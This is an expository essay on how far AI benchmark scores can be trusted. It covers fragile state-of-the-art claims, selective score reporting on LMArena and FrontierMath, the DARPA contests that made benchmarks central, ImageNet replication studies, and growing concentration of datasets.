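Branford and Kraft draw a harsher conclusion from these figures, that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This goes too far, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its makers never argued that it does. On the other hand, the reviewers were generous in arriving at 53.4%, since they accepted even a suggestion by the makers that their design captured users' intentions better. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so the figures that depend on judgement are approximate. The 16% for statistical tests is probably the most reliable, because a paper either reports them or doesn't. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

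A loose link between a test and the ability it is meant to measure matters more as others come to depend on the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, points out that benchmarks help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

### First on average

When a benchmark combines several tasks, papers usually call the model with the highest mean score the state of the art. In *Position*, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six major AI conferences for that phrase. In 2025, the share of abstracts containing it ranged from 20% at ACL, a language conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Only CVPR and AAAI were above 30%. Across all six, the share was about 29%, down from 33% in 2021. A search like this also counts papers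 that only test other people's state-of-the-art models, and it misses papers that claim "the best performance" instead.

Oh argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than a higher mean. They expect the improvement to be sizeable, to show up on most tasks, and to survive small changes to the benchmark. Oh turns each expectation into a simple test. Take the model with the better mean and write δ for its lead over a rival on one task, negative if it loses. With *k* tasks, the three quantities are

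$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } \delta}{\text{standard deviation of } \delta}, \qquad WR = \frac{\text{tasks with } \delta > 0}{k}, \qquad BP = \frac{m}{k}$$

where *m* is the smallest number of tasks whose removal would wipe out the lead. The first is an effect size, which compares the average lead with how much the lead varies from task to task. The second is the win rate, and the third is the breakdown point. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the win rate 0.6 or less, or the breakdown point 0.2 or less.

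Suppose the first model trails the second by one point on each of four tasks and leads by nine on a fifth. Its mean lead is one point, so it ranks first. The standard deviation of its leads is about 4.5, which gives an effect size of about 0.22, just enough to pass. Its win rate is 0.2, which clearly fails. Without the fifth task, it would trail by one point on average, so its breakdown point is also 0.2, which fails too. Someone who needed the fifth task would still be right to choose this model, but anyone else should probably choose the second.

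A model that leads by a tenth of a point on every task passes all three tests, because its lead never varies. Despite its name, "effect size" here measures how steady a lead is across tasks, so a model can pass with a lead too small for anyone to notice.

Oh applied the tests to ten public rankings, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or among all 14 where a ranking had only 14.

| Ranking | What it compares | Tasks | Fragile pairs (%) |
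|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | general knowledge | 57 | 39 |
| Open VLM | understanding images and text | 29 | 42 |
| LiveBench | language models, on recent questions | 21 | 44 |
| Open ASR | speech recognition | 8 | 46 |
| VBench | video generation | 16 | 54 |
| TabArena, regression | predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 58 |
| TabArena, multiclass | sorting table rows into several classes | 8 | 59 |
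| TabArena, binary | sorting table rows into two classes | 30 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | forecasting | 72 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | forecasting | 72 | 75 |

Pooling the roughly 1,700 pairs gives a fragile share of 52%, which matches Oh's summary that more than half of the comparisons fail at least one test. The share varies by benchmark, though. The two with the worst results supply five of the ten rows, and both rankings of language models are below half. The last two rows are for the same models on the same data, with only the metric changed. Squaring the errors, which lets a single bad forecast dominate the average, raises the fragile share from 62% to 75%.

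On HELM MMLU, Oh also varied how many models to include. Among the top 10, 53% of pairs were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. This is to be expected, since the leaders are close together and a model in 50th place is usually worse at nearly everything. In the snapshot Oh used, first and second place were 0.07 percentage points apart. At least on the one leaderboard where Oh checked, the ranking is therefore least reliable where people make claims about the state of the art.

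Adding tasks doesn't make comparisons between models less fragile. Oh found that 30% of model pairs were fragile on a sample of 7 MMLU subjects, and 39% on all 57. More subjects give a more precise mean, but they don't make one model better than the other on every subject.

The choice of tasks can even decide which model wins. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and ranked the models again using only four tasks at a time. The 70 possible sets of four produced six different winners, and the order of the top three changed with nearly every set. They call this a lottery because a method has to suit the tasks that the community happens to have settled on before anyone will regard it as superior. Only six of the roughly 55 models ever came first, so the benchmark did identify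 a group of strong models, but it was poor at identifying the best one.

Differences in how researchers run a test can affect scores more than differences between the methods they are comparing. Liao and colleagues note that in machine translation, unstated settings in the usual metric, BLEU, can shift a score by as much as 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated first place from second on one popular dataset. They also describe comparisons in which researchers carefully tuned the new method and neglected the old one. In recommender systems, a simple technique from before the neural network era beat all the newer methods once someone tuned it properly.

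Engineers might object that they have to choose some model, and that the one with the best average is a sensible choice. Oh agrees that averages help people find good models, and disputes only the conclusion that the model with the best average is better in general. Researchers could easily write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead, and it would usually be true.

### Choosing which score to publish

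In the cases so far, the score has been an honest measurement of one model. A company with many candidate models can also choose which of their scores the public sees.

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, the most prominent ranking of chatbots by human preference. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players of games. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points wins between 51% and 52%.

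Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested by Meta between January and March 2025, all before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 tested by Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

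Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are equally good, because every score includes some luck:

$$E[\max(s_1, \dots, s_N)] > E[s_i]$$

If 27 identical models were each scored with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the models' true level. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

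LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena argues that the gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. It also says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the gain, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that such numbers depend on how much variation the simulation assumes, and this seems right.

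Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of Singh's team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as their paper acknowledges, and LMArena is defending its own product with its own analysis. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect, but its reply concedes more about the ranking itself than it seems to. If 17 points is ordinary noise, then so are the four places between two copies of the same model, and readers of the leaderboard should give little weight to a lead of that size. LMArena (2025) has since changed its policy so that, if a company tests more than ten versions at once, the published score is "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. The scores of versions that are never released remain private.

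Singh and colleagues also worry that companies with more models on the site collect more of its users' requests and can train on them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The experiment is still a fair illustration of Goodhart's law, since the model got better at the kind of question on the test but improved little on other tasks.

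LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. That holds only if the company then releases the version that earned the score. Meta's launch announcement of April 2025, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The version people could download was different. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the entry had "Experimental" in its name, but readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the public model. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. AINews reports that the Arena's organisers apologised, changed their rules and tested the public version, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

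Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and blamed uneven results on early problems in the software that ran the models. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST and by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft quote him explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This supports the charge of selection, but not of training on the tests. Selection is still a serious problem, because a column of scores from several models doesn't describe any system that a person could use.

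The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, was about who could see the questions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, where earlier models had managed about 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a set held back for independent checks. In the same statement, Epoch AI admits that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI denied that the data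 had guided the development of o3 at all.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers had to take its word that it hadn't, which a held-out test is supposed to make unnecessary. The held-back set was the proper safeguard, but it was still incomplete when the dispute began.

The answer key later turned out to contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier three months after that update, so its score and o3's 25% come from substantially different tests.

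## How benchmark scores became the test of progress

OpenAI both funded FrontierMath and competed on it. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, began running AI contests in the late 1980s, it kept those roles separate, funding the work while researchers competed on data they had not seen. DARPA wanted to know whether its funding was producing results, which had been surprisingly hard to determine.

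### Thirty years without a scoreboard

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. It distinguishes two ways of judging scientific work. In organic evaluation, reviewers and then the wider field weigh a result by many values, such as novelty, simplicity, cost and how much it explains. Nobody is in charge, and the verdict can take years because it emerges largely as other researchers take up an idea or ignore it. In formal evaluation, someone with authority chooses one value, or very few, and a standard way to measure it, which gives a quick answer. Most sciences use both. For example, microbiologists may argue for years over a theory of how a bacterium behaves, but a treatment based on it is tested in a clinical trial.

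Early AI researchers relied on organic evaluation, but it never worked because they disagreed about what they were trying to build. John McCarthy pursued logical reasoning, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules interacting, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks inspired by neurons. Researchers often demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks, and success there was little evidence that the ideas would work on harder problems. DARPA's computing programme began with the motto "Fund people, not projects!", and for decades the agency gave a few elite universities two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, when a grant holder gave a talk, they watched the speaker and the other grant holders for signs of confidence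 or nervousness.

The money ran out after a boom in expert systems, programs that reason from facts and if-then rules supplied by specialists. They did well on narrow problems, such as working out which loans a bank customer qualified for. But people had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand, and whatever they left out could lead to absurd errors. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between such diseases and a patient's sex. By the late 1980s start-ups were closing and grants were no longer easy to get. Koch and Peterson put much of the blame on the lack of evaluation, which had let researchers rely on promises. Better testing might have made the decline less severe, but expert systems would still have lost customers to cheap personal computers.

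### The speech contests

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and the field had little funding for most of the next fifteen years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which teams would write programs to transcribe speech. The team whose program got the most words right on new recordings would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

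Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had a system based on hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies had a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats the sounds in a recording as evidence about words it cannot observe directly. In outline, it chooses the words *w* that maximise

$$P(w) \times P(\text{sounds} \mid w)$$

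The first factor is how likely those words are in the language, and the second is how likely they are to produce those sounds. Both are estimated from examples. BBN's system won narrowly, which might have been luck. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical system won decisively.

Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The contests showed which program transcribed more words, something years of argument had not settled, but they did not refute the linguists' theories of language. The metric was crude because it gave a misheard "the" the same weight as a misheard "not". Koch and Peterson report no scores, and part of their account comes from John Makhoul, who helped to build the winning system.

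DARPA did not invent testing programs on shared data. In a summary of his book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s. Machine learning researchers also had their own reasons to want more testing. In his critical 2006 essay *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Drummond credits much of the growth in testing to a 1988 journal editorial by Pat Langley, which called for more experiments, and to the UCI repository, a collection of datasets that soon made comparisons easy. This complicates Koch and Peterson's claim that the field surrendered its autonomy to a funder. Some researchers were already moving towards performance tests, and DARPA gave them a strong reason to care about the results by funding the winner.

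### From a funder's tool to a condition of publication

Contests spread from speech and language to information retrieval and computer vision, and academic conferences began to host them without DARPA. Companies later took over much of the sponsorship. Researchers also found a running record of the best scores useful between contests. On such a leaderboard, small gains looked like routine progress and a sudden jump suggested an innovation.

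Koch and Peterson say that, over time, a state-of-the-art result replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. "Necessary" is too strong if they mean it literally. Oh searched abstracts from six major conferences and found that even in 2025 fewer than a third contained the phrase "state-of-the-art", though papers can claim a record in other words. What Gururaja's interviewees said about reviewers fits a weaker claim, that a record score was the surest way to get a paper accepted.

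The change also shows in how researchers presented their results. In the field's early decades, many papers included a learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose two methods have these curves:

| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 95% |

One method may work best for a hospital with a thousand labelled scans, and another for a company with a hundred thousand. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, shows both results. A benchmark table normally gives only the result for the largest amount, where the second method is the state of the art. When reviewers expected learning curves, researchers had a reason to work on methods that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson report that accuracy tables have largely replaced these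 curves.

Theorists of the time also weighed accuracy against other values. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which asks how many examples a program needs to be fairly sure of a low error rate. In the simplest case, the program picks any rule that fits its examples from a list of *H* possible rules, one of which is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate will be no higher than ε if the number of examples *n* satisfies

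$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

About 340 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% when there are a million possible rules, and about 610 are enough when there are a trillion. The same formula includes accuracy, the amount of data needed and simplicity. Valiant also required that the program finish in a reasonable time.

Theories of this kind were little help with large neural networks, which often predict better as they grow. The theorist Rishi Sonthali summed up the modern attitude for Koch and Peterson: "just make it bigger. And somehow nothing bad happened." The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, but its builders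 had found a way to train it on graphics cards, which let them increase that number to 60 million.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers. Researchers competing on accuracy had a strong reason to adopt deep learning, because it was the most accurate method. Since nobody could explain well how the networks reached their answers, reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything except the score. The revised study argues that this left the field with a "monoculture" devoted to building ever larger models.

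Some researchers objected, including Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who compared deep learning to alchemy at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods because they come with a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. His criticism could also apply to a field that studies only what it can score.

### Peace, and some early doubts

Benchmarks also spared researchers many arguments. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) suggests that this is largely why they became so influential in a field that has always been quarrelsome. A linguist and a statistician who disagree about what language is can still agree that the program that gets more words right is better. Campolo compares this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis when outsiders stopped trusting their judgement. Pierce's letter had put speech researchers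 in a similar position, and they could use scores to show sceptical funders that they were making progress.

At first many researchers resented being graded. One told the linguist Mark Liberman that it was "like being in first grade again". According to Liberman, they were soon testing their own systems as often as they could, and he called the cycle of training and testing "addictive". Campolo offers this as a hypothesis in a short commentary that relies heavily on Liberman's recollections, but it helps to explain why researchers kept up the practice even when no funder required it.

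Benchmarks prevent disputes only while people accept the test, as the arguments over Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath showed. Nor can anyone tell from the scores why a community chose one benchmark over another. Someone has to make that choice before the competition starts, and researchers who join later usually take it as given.

Drummond raised his doubts in 2006, six years before AlexNet. At the time, researchers usually compared two algorithms on a selection of UCI datasets and picked the winner by counting statistically significant differences. He argued that reviewers accepted tiny gains if they were statistically significant and rejected new ideas without such gains.

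He also doubted that the datasets resembled the world. In one dataset of DNA sequences, half the examples were positive, whereas the real ratio is closer to 1 in 20. If a program is right about 95% of the positive cases and 95% of the negative ones, then 95% of its positive answers are correct on the balanced dataset. With twenty negatives for every positive, fewer than half of its positive answers are correct, although its accuracy is still 95%.

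Drummond's main worry was that researchers neglect what they cannot measure. Early machine learning researchers thought it very important that people could understand how a program reached its decisions. He argued that interest then declined at least partly because nobody knew how to measure the quality of an explanation. The most accurate methods were also often the hardest to understand, and it is hard to separate the two causes.

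He also predicted that gains on a single measure would keep shrinking and that progress would suffer. He was wrong about accuracy, since some of the field's largest gains were still to come. But those gains came from networks that nobody could interpret, so his prediction holds up better for explanation.

### Why the contests worked

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits the speed of AI progress to three research habits more than to deep learning. Researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete on a common task with a public score. When they do all three, others can reproduce a new result within minutes and start improving it.

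Donoho describes what goes wrong when a field lacks one of three habits. Without shared data, researchers cannot check or compare results. Without shared code, as in the million-dollar Netflix contest to predict film ratings, they cannot build on the winning entry, which may be just a collection of lucky adjustments. Without a common task, they each explore a different question and nobody can tell who has made an advance. A score on a common task gives the whole community one thing to improve, so researchers can see whose work is worth copying.

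According to Donoho, other methods would have improved much as neural networks did if they had received the same money and attention. He points out that contests had produced human-level results on fingerprints, faces and voices before deep learning. Koch and Peterson disagree because they found that rival methods could not make the same use of graphics cards and huge datasets. There is no way to test what equal investment would have produced. OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code after GPT-3 in 2020, and progress did not stall, which counts against Donoho's argument about sharing. Sharing may still have been essential for building the field, even if some later advances did not depend on it.

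Hardt's defence is more surprising because he begins by accepting the critics' complaints about narrow goals, gaming, bias and exploited labour. "All of this is true," he writes. He then asks why benchmarks worked anyway, even though researchers broke the main statistical rule for using them.

The rule is to keep the test set locked away. Suppose someone fixes *k* models in advance and scores them all on *n* random test cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within this distance of the model's true error rate:

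$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the gap between a model's test score and its true accuracy is at most 1.4 percentage points for one model and 3 points for a million models. Testing many models therefore does little harm in itself. But the guarantee fails once people use the scores to design the next model, because their models may gradually fit the quirks of those test cases. Machine learning researchers did use scores this way. They put the test sets on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark.

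Reusing test sets did much less damage than the theory allowed. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their scores on one test set as often as the rules let them, but the final ranking used another that they had never been scored on. The paper compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

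### A second ImageNet

In the best-known check, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the original source, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers from the same online marketplace and gave them the original instructions. Then they tested models from about a decade of research.

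Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which cancelled out about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

*S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the wider pools of images they represent. The first part is the effect of fitting models to the old test set. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two pools, and the third is the effect of chance, which was too small to explain the drop.

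If overfitting were the main cause, newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier scores. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scored one point higher on the old test scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they got almost exactly the old scores when they kept only the easiest images.

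In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced much of the gap to how the new test set was matched to the old one. The matching used the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its label, and noise in those estimates skewed the comparison. After a correction, only about 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of flaws in the models than it first seemed, and overfitting could explain even less of it.

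The order of the models hardly changed, except near the top. AlexNet was 64th on both tests. The model that had been first fell to third, and the one that had been fourth rose to first. They had scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones after rounding, with a margin of error of about ±0.9 points.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the field's methods suited only ImageNet-like pictures. They built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but it shares none of ImageNet's categories, and software chose the images by their captions, with no human labelling. They trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet to recent ones, and gave each the same amount of tuning. Accuracy was far lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but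 the nine designs ranked in the same order. This is strong evidence that the decade's progress was real. However, the designs were landmarks spread over that decade, with large gaps in performance between them, so the result is only weak evidence about the order of any two neighbours on a leaderboard.

Stable rankings can coexist with the fragile leads that Oh found because a harder test lowers every model's score, so large differences survive, but a small lead can vanish with a change of images. Researchers can also make progress while accepting many false improvements. If they adopt a hundred small changes because each appeared to raise the score, and sixty add half a point each while forty subtract a third of a point each, they gain about 17 points overall, even though two in five of the published claims were wrong. A benchmark can therefore guide a field well over ten years and still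 be unreliable for choosing between this month's two best models.

Whether the same holds for language models is less clear. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

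The average tau was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each test, average tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, so much of the disagreement apparently came from unequal preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) stress in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that preparing a model for a type of task is not cheating but does distort comparisons. The models in the 2026 study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple choice, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

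Giving every model the same tuning before a test might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models developers as players in a game and proves that under current benchmarks no set of strategies is stable, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. With equal tuning, under mild conditions, there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by underlying quality. But companies now choose which benchmarks to feature at a launch, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the featured ones serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. A company that uses scores to position its product has little reason to want every model tuned equally.

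### The argument from results

The field organised in this way has produced major results. Programs translate between many of the world's languages, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the problem of predicting proteins' shapes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer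 checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proof is better evidence of ability than any benchmark score. The model helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics. It could not have memorised the answer from its training data, since nobody had it, and the result does not depend on which questions someone chose for a test. The proof is therefore evidence against the suspicion that rising scores in mathematics reflected only better test-taking.

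How much of this progress is due to benchmarking is harder to determine. Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that the progress is real must accept that benchmarks have "in some sense" worked, but he calls this an observation made in hindsight. There is no AI field with the same computers but no leaderboards to compare against. Donoho himself estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as when the smartphone era began. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, more than three times what the US government spent. Resources on that scale would probably have produced some of the progress under almost any system of evaluation.

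Contests can also fail when the data or methods are inadequate. In 2017 social scientists organised one to predict how the lives of children in a long-running study would turn out. According to Koch and Peterson, the machine learning models of the time could not overcome the sparseness of the data. The protein contests, which had run for decades before AlphaFold, gave DeepMind a clear target and a trusted way to show that it had hit it, but researchers still needed a better method and enough known structures to train it on.

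Benchmarks most clearly deserve credit for progress in two cases, the speech contests of 1987 and 1988 and the ImageNet contest of 2012. Each time, a method that many experts had dismissed beat the favourites on a measure those experts had already accepted, and money and talent followed. Without a common score, the experts could have gone on dismissing the method for years. This was a large contribution, but it came from helping people choose between methods that had already existed for decades.

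The results also do not prove that accuracy was the only measure that would have worked. AlphaFold's success left biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold, and a field that scored explanations might have produced something different, perhaps more slowly. Contests can also use measures other than accuracy. Donoho describes Benchopt, a benchmarking system for optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. Benchopt compares algorithms by running time as well as by the quality of their solutions, and a computer can calculate both without human judgement.

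## How benchmarks shape research priorities

The 2012 ImageNet contest led researchers to recognise the value of neural networks, which many of them had dismissed, and changed what they worked on. Within two years nearly all the entries used neural networks. A benchmark that can change a field so quickly may also affect which datasets people use, who can afford to compete and which questions seem worth asking. But faster computers, commercial demand and the fact that neural networks worked would have pushed research in some of the same directions, and much of the evidence does not separate their effects from the benchmark's.

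### Methods

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, ask why that contest mattered so much. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision competitions with neural networks in the sixteen months before it, and neural networks had also produced promising results in speech recognition, but neither success had nearly as much effect.

When Jia Deng and his colleagues first presented the ImageNet database in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not manage one. In 2010 the ImageNet contest had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. It ran as a "taster" event beside the established image classification contest, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 classes and 19,737 images. After 2012 researchers came to expect progress from larger datasets and more computing power. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing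 power behind the most notable AI systems doubled about every two years until 2012, growing about 1.4-fold a year. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year.

Dotan and Milli argue that deep learning and the standards that favour it rose together. Neural networks usually need a great deal of data and computing power, while rivals such as support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, often did better on small datasets. Comparing methods only where data and computing power are plentiful therefore favours neural networks. On this view, such comparisons could show that deep learning was the better approach only if people also agreed that progress means a higher score, regardless of how much data and electricity it took.

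The logic is sound, but the history supports only part of it. ImageNet's makers collected the images before anyone entered a neural network in the contest, so nobody had designed the test to suit the winner. For two years other methods had the same training images, and the best of them got 25.8% wrong, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet. In 2012 researchers were also guessing that success with photographs would carry over to other problems, and the guess turned out well. Dotan and Milli still listed logical reasoning among deep learning's weaker areas in 2020, but Alpöge found his 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a deep learning model.

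Their argument is stronger for the years after the contest. Facebook and Google developed software that made neural networks much easier to build, and chip makers designed hardware for training them. Getting started with neural networks took a student far less effort in 2018 than in 2008, which was a reason to choose them even for problems where another method might have worked as well.

Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces variety. To measure it, they searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast papers on each appeared. The rate for deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

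Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning grew by displacing other approaches. But in a growing field, an approach's share of papers can fall without anyone abandoning it. An approach with 200 papers a year has 10% of a field that publishes 2,000, but only 2.5% of one that publishes 8,000. The same curves would appear if existing specialists carried on as before and nearly all newcomers chose deep learning. The field's effort would still have narrowed, but less severely than the phrase "crowding out" suggests.

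Deep learning itself also narrowed. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how the transformer, a network designed for translation in 2017, spread to nearly everything else. Until then, researchers had mostly used one kind of network for images and another for text. By 2022 transformers led the main leaderboards for both. Many researchers welcomed the change because people working on vision and people working on language could now read each other's papers. A drawback is that a transformer relates every word in a passage to every other, so doubling the length of the passage roughly quadruples the computation, whereas in the earlier text networks it only doubled.

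Koch and Peterson's explanation is partly about careers. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best-scoring model.

### Datasets

The best evidence on datasets comes from Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, an earlier study by the same Bernard Koch. They used Papers With Code, a website on which researchers and Facebook's AI laboratory catalogued papers, datasets and results. Their first analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. For each task they measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets, with the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality:

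$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if researchers used one of them 70 times and the other three 10 times each.

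Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch described this as communities "using fewer and fewer benchmark datasets", but the coefficient can also rise without anyone giving up an old dataset. If researchers on the four-dataset task published four more datasets and used each new one twice, the coefficient would rise from 0.60 to about 0.72. Some of the increase may therefore come from a growing supply of datasets that hardly anyone uses.

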